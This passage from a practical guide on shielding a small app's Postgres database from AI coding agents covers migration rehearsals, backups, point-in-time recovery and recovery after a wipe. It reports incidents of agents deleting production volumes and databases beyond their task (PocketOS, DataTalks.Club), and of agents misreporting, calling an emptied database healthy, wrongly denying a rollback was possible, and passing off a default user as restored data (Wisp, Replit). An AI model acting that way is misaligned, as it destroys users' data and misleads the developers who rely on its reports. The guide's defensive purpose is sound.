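createdb -h localhost rehearsal
psql -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 \
  -d postgresql://localhost/rehearsal -f live.sql
```

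Before the rename, this query gives the number of accounts and a short fingerprint of all the names in order:

```sql
SELECT count(*), md5(string_agg(full_name, '|' ORDER BY id))
FROM users;
```

After the migration, the developer runs it again with `display_name`. If the results match, the names have survived. The botched rename would leave the count at 10,000 but the fingerprint blank. Counting the recipes the same way would show that the `JOIN` left 84,800 instead of 85,000.

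The copy contains personal data, so the developer should delete it afterwards or mask it before an agent works with it. Masking can hide the problem that the rehearsal is meant to find. If a script gives every account a new invented email address, two accounts that shared one no longer do, and the uniqueness rule passes. Replacing each address with a value calculated from it keeps the duplicates:

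```sql
UPDATE users SET email = md5(email) || '@example.invalid';
```

A rehearsal can't cover rows that users add after the copy, and it doesn't protect the live database from an unrelated reset. It also reveals only the problems that somebody checks for. In July, Madden announced a hosted service that would copy the production database, try the migration on the copy and report success or failure, so that developers would know "with certainty" whether it was safe. The botched rename runs without an error, so that report wouldn't be enough without a check on the names. By September, Madden was describing the service only as something Prisma could build.

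### The dispute over responsibility

Madden writes that these losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." In this view, database tools have for decades relied on users to know which commands are dangerous. This explains why Prisma's shadow database destroyed live data both for agents and for people typing commands themselves. Madden is promoting a new product, but the criticism is more credible because it also covers Prisma's own earlier versions. It doesn't explain the PocketOS loss, which involved no migration tool.

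Crane blamed Cursor for its controls on the agent, and Railway for its broad token permissions and backup arrangements. He wrote, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API". He explained how a login problem in staging could lead to the loss of production data, but said less about PocketOS's own part, which was to leave a powerful token in a file the agent could read.

Other people blame developers who give agents live credentials, as one forum user did after guitarfire's agent emptied a beta app's database. Access explains why the same agent is harmless in one project and destructive in another. But the criticism applies poorly when the developer didn't know the agent had access, as at Wisp, or didn't know what that access allowed, as at PocketOS. It also doesn't explain why an agent fixing a login would delete a database.

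The three views are compatible, since a more cautious agent, a narrower token or a delay on deletion would each have prevented the immediate loss at PocketOS. The practical difference is who can make each change. The recipe app's developer can't retrain the model or redesign Railway's API, but can change a password today. The developer is also the one who answers to the 10,000 users, regardless of who else is at fault.

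### A minimum for the recipe app

The times below are rough guesses for a developer who knows the app but has never created a database role.

| Step | What it prevents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the live database's structure, without its rows, into a new development database. Add sample recipes and put the new address in `.env`. | Development commands reaching users' data | 20 minutes |
| Keep the live address only in the hosting company's settings, change the password, and log out of the company's tool on the laptop. | An agent using an old or forgotten login | 15 minutes |
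| Connect the published app as `recipes_web` and keep the owner's password in a password manager. | Dropped tables and columns if the app's password leaks, though not deleted rows | 20 minutes |
| Update Prisma to the newest release of version 7. | Live databases used as shadow databases, and some forced resets | 10 minutes |
| For each schema change, read the SQL, rehearse it on a fresh copy, and run it on the live database by hand after a backup. | Botched renames, missing rows and invented values | 20 minutes each time |

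The first four steps take a little over an hour and only have to be done once. If the developer has to skip something, it should be the Prisma update, because an agent without the owner's password can't reset the live database with any version of Prisma.

The rehearsal is the only measure that keeps taking time. Retyping all the recipes would take about 7,000 hours, so a 20-minute rehearsal is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them by more than one in 21,000. Mashraki estimates that setting up schema files and automatic checks for a first service takes a day. That setup can wait until several people or agents are changing the recipe app's schema at once.

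## Recovering data after an agent has deleted it

If an agent empties the recipe app's database despite these precautions, the developer needs a copy from before the loss. Some copies that look like backups are lost along with the original.

### What makes a copy a backup

A copy is a backup if it survives the loss of the original, if the credentials that can delete the original can't delete the copy, and if somebody has already restored data from it.

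A replica, a second database that repeats every change made to the first, doesn't count as a backup. Google's chapter *Data Integrity* explains that replication sends a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. Copies in the same cloud account are also at risk. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), replication between regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

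A backup can also fail to restore. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer had two backups of production data, about 1.1 GB in all. Each attempt to restore one created a volume that never attached to the database, and Railway's system then removed the volume.

For the recipe app, a nightly job could export the database to storage at a different company, using a key that can add files but not delete or overwrite them. The developer can test an exported file on the laptop:

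```sh
createdb -h localhost restore_test
pg_restore --exit-on-error --no-owner -h localhost \
  -d restore_test recipes-2026-03-10.dump
```

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends recording how long the restore took and how old the backup file was. The restore time is roughly how long the app would be down, and the file's age is how much recent work users would lose. The file doesn't contain the photos or the key that decrypts private notes, so these must be backed up separately.

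### How DataTalks.Club lost its database and its snapshots

DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, lost its course platform's database in February 2026. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on alexeyondata.

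Grigorev was moving the website of a new, unlaunched project to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed AWS with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has created. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added the new project to the course platform's Terraform setup, although Claude Code had advised him to keep them apart. The loss then happened in four steps:

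1. Grigorev had changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed and started to create everything again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview, he says that the plan listed a hundred new resources instead of five or six, and that the agent was already creating them because he had turned off its permission prompts.
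2. He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive over the current state file, and he did not notice.
4. The agent couldn't delete some duplicates individually, so it proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev let it run. The file now listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

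Grigorev expected to restore the snapshot that AWS had made at 2 a.m., but the snapshots were gone too. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that AWS deletes a database's automated backups along with it unless the customer chooses to keep them, but doesn't delete snapshots the customer made by hand. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* notes that Terraform deletes the automated backups by default. AWS turns on deletion protection for databases created in its web console, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform and enabled the protection only after the deletion.

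AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. To report the problem, he had to buy a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. If the hidden snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it lacked the homework that students had submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. He doesn't mention that homework in either of his descriptions of the incident. AWS says recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion, which is too uncertain to rely on.

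A nightly job now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple count on it. This tests the restore and leaves a recent copy ready for use. Grigorev also exports the data to storage that Terraform does not manage. The exports are apparently in the same AWS account, so an agent with full control of that account could delete them too. He accepts some risks of this kind because he runs the platform alone.

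### PocketOS and the hosting company's own copies

Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the volume that the agent deleted. Railway's *Backups* warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane says in his post (from a copy saved on Readwise) that this is buried in the documentation.

Railway had other copies because, Abdelwahab writes, it keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site in case of a hardware failure or a disaster at a data centre. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable, so Crane's customers were reconstructing bookings from emails while a recent copy still existed. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. This fits the two days in Computing's report if most of that time passed before they spoke.

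Other customers have had less luck. One customer's Railway volume disappeared on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS's. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told the customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay after the PocketOS case, and it now covers backups too.

The delay doesn't help if the tables are deleted but the volume is intact. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same rescue after an SQL command destroyed a business's bookings, customer records and financial records. The pinned answer was that the disaster backups cover deleted infrastructure, not data lost to commands run inside a working database. If an agent reset the recipe app's database with Prisma, the developer would be in docrocket-mad's position, not Crane's.

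### Snapshots, dumps and point-in-time recovery

A snapshot copies the whole disk as it was at one moment. A dump exports the schema and rows to a file that any compatible database server can load. Point-in-time recovery can return a database to almost any chosen minute.

Point-in-time recovery works because PostgreSQL writes every change to a log, which it also needs to recover from crashes. The developer, or more often the hosting company, periodically makes a full copy of the database's files and continuously saves the log elsewhere. To recover, they load the full copy and replay the log up to the chosen time. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* gives the example of somebody who drops a table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, notices at noon on Wednesday, and returns the database to 5:14 p.m. on Tuesday. A dump can't serve as the starting point, because it lacks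 the information needed to replay the log.

| Method | Newest data it can restore | Main limits on Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | From the last snapshot | Disappears if someone wipes the volume; restores only to the same project and environment |
| Dump | From the last export | The developer has to set it up |
| Point-in-time recovery | From just before the loss | Covers about four weeks, and nothing from before the developer turned it on |

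PostgreSQL normally archives a log file only once it reaches 16 MB. The recipe app writes so little that its latest changes could exist only on the server for hours, and they would be lost if the server's disk failed. A setting makes PostgreSQL archive the log after a fixed time, and about a minute is reasonable according to the manual.

Of Railway's three methods, only a dump stored outside the project survives the deletion of the whole project. Railway's example stores these dumps inside the same project, so another company's storage is safer. The recipe app should have both point-in-time recovery and a nightly dump. At Railway's storage price of $0.015 per GB a month, storing a month of dumps of 85,000 recipes would probably cost a few cents.

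### Diagnosing a wipe

The recipe app's `recipes` table looks the same whether a command deleted its rows, truncated it, or dropped it and built it again. Knowing which of these happened helps the developer find the command and choose the time to restore to. PostgreSQL keeps some evidence:

```sql
SELECT c.relname, c.reltuples, s.n_tup_ins, s.n_tup_del
FROM pg_class c
JOIN pg_stat_user_tables s ON s.relid = c.oid;
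```

The columns `n_tup_ins` and `n_tup_del` count the rows that programs have inserted and deleted over the table's life. `reltuples` is PostgreSQL's estimate of the current number of rows, or −1 if it has made no estimate yet.

| | `DELETE` | `TRUNCATE` | Dropped and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n_tup_ins` | High | High | Near zero |
| `n_tup_del` | High | Unchanged | Near zero |
| `reltuples` | The old estimate, later 0 | −1 | −1 |

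In an example in Postgres Pro's *Database and table*, both counters show 1,000 after someone inserts 1,000 rows and then deletes them.

Wisp found −1 for all its important tables and almost no recorded deletions. It treats the −1 as proof that the tables were new, but recent versions of PostgreSQL also show −1 after `TRUNCATE`. The absence of the table in which Prisma records past migrations is better evidence, because truncating the other tables would have left that table in place. Its absence also ruled out Wisp's automatic deployments as the cause, because the command they run would have left rows in that table.

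The surviving data narrowed the search further. PostgreSQL also uses the word "schema" for a named group of tables. Every schema that Prisma managed in Wisp's database was empty, but the one managed by a different program still held months of data. Dropping the whole database would have deleted that data too, so Wisp searched the agent's transcripts for Prisma commands.

The counters can also return to zero after a server crash, so low numbers alone are weak evidence. Wisp suggests that replaying the log might reverse a mass `DELETE`, but that recovering dropped tables requires a backup. Point-in-time recovery requires both an earlier full copy and the log in either case.

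Before repairing anything, the developer should take the app offline and save the damaged database. PostgreSQL's manual recommends copying all the database's files, or at least the log, which may contain changes not yet saved elsewhere. docrocket-mad had made such a copy and was trying to extract the lost records from the log, but the thread ends before it is clear whether this worked.

### Why a reverse migration does not restore values

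Many migration tools let developers write a script to reverse each migration, but the script can't restore values that are no longer in the database, as with the dropped `display_name` column. An agent may still suggest running it after a loss because it is quick and usually finishes without an error.

| Migration | Reverse migration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `full_name` to `display_name` | Rename it back | Every name is intact |
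| Drop `private_notes` | Add the column again | Every note is blank |
| Cut titles to 40 characters | Allow longer titles | The titles are still cut |
| Delete duplicate accounts, then forbid duplicates | Allow duplicates again | The deleted accounts are still missing |
| Add `servings` | Drop the column | Everything users have entered in it is gone |

In the last case, the original migration was harmless, but reversing it destroys data. If version 0.5 has a bug on the search page, the developer can return to the old code and keep the `servings` column.

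### A loss at 18:00

Suppose the recipe app makes a dump at 03:00, when it has 85,000 recipes. Users add 400 more during the day. At 18:00 an agent resets the database, and Prisma rebuilds the tables. The app keeps running, as it did at Wisp, so people who log in get new, empty accounts. By the time the developer notices at 20:00, users have saved 50 recipes in these new accounts.

| Repair | Recipes afterwards | Recipes lost |
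|---|---|---|
| Replace the live database with the dump | 85,000 | 450 |
| Load the dump into a new database and add the 50 recent recipes | 85,050 | 400 |
| Recover to 17:59 in a new database and add the 50 recent recipes | 85,450 | Any saved in the last minute |

The dump also lacks the day's corrections to older recipes, and it still contains recipes that users deleted that day. Restoring it brings back accounts erased after 03:00, which remain until the developer erases them again.

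The 50 recipes need new numbers when they are added, because the reset restarted the numbering and the new recipe 7 is different from the old recipe 7. The recipes' authors have new account numbers too, so the developer has to match people by email address. An ordinary `JOIN` on the addresses would omit recipes from people who first signed up after 18:00, because they have no old account to match.

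Without point-in-time recovery, the developer may still find some of the 400 recipes in the search index, cached pages or logs. The search index is one of the best of these sources, but an agent that rebuilds it from the empty database would erase the recipes it holds.

If the agent had only emptied `display_name` at 18:00, replacing the whole database would do needless damage, because all 85,400 recipes would still be there. The developer could load the dump's `users` table as `old_users` and copy back just the names:

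```sql
UPDATE users u SET display_name = o.display_name
FROM old_users o
WHERE o.id = u.id AND u.display_name IS NULL;
```

The last condition protects names that users have already typed in again. People who joined after 03:00 would have to do that themselves.

### Damage that outlasts the good backups

Users notice a wipe within hours, but a faulty form in a recipe app can destroy one recipe at a time for weeks unnoticed. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty code was released.

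Suppose version 0.6 comes out on 1 April with the form that replaces old ingredients with an empty list whenever somebody saves a recipe, and the developer discovers this on 10 May. Railway keeps daily snapshots for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. The oldest daily snapshot is therefore from 4 May, and the oldest weekly one is from 13 April at the earliest. If the app makes monthly snapshots, there may also be one from 20 March.

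No single snapshot has the newest intact copy of every recipe, so the developer has to find each one and merge it into the current database. A recipe that lost its ingredients on 5 April is intact only in the March snapshot. One that lost them on 2 May is also intact in the late-April snapshots, which include its owner's more recent changes. A recipe written on 25 March and damaged on 5 April has no intact copy in any snapshot.

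Keeping backups for longer would help, but it would also retain data for longer after users have had it erased. A measure with fewer drawbacks is to count the recipes without ingredients every night and send a warning if the number jumps. Google runs similar checks on Gmail, whose developers expect to learn of inconsistent data within 24 hours.

### When the agent that caused the loss proposes the repair

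The agent that wiped DataTalks.Club's database was cleaning up duplicates it had created by mistake. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in saying this, and people also make losses worse under pressure, but the risk is a good reason to withdraw the agent's write access before discussing repairs with it.

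The developer should check several things before accepting the agent's plan:

- **The extent of the damage.** Wisp's agent called an emptied database healthy. The developer should count the rows and look at a few known accounts.
- **Whether a backup exists.** Replit's agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered his data, as Fortune (2025) reported. The hosting company's backup page and its support staff are better sources.
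- **Where the repair will write.** It should restore to a new database, so that a failed attempt leaves the damaged one as it was. Railway's point-in-time recovery does this automatically.
- **What any clean-up command will delete.** At DataTalks.Club the state file changed after Grigorev had told the agent what to remove. Running `terraform plan -destroy` just before the real command would have listed the production database.
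- **Whether the rows are the original ones.** In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, Replit's agent reports that it found the users table empty and has "restored" it with a default user. An agent could likewise refill the recipe app from its sample-data script, and the site would look fine to anyone who didn't search for their own recipes.

With a read-only login, the agent can still help by writing queries that compare the restored copy with the damaged one. The developer should keep the damaged copy until users have had a few weeks to report anything missing.
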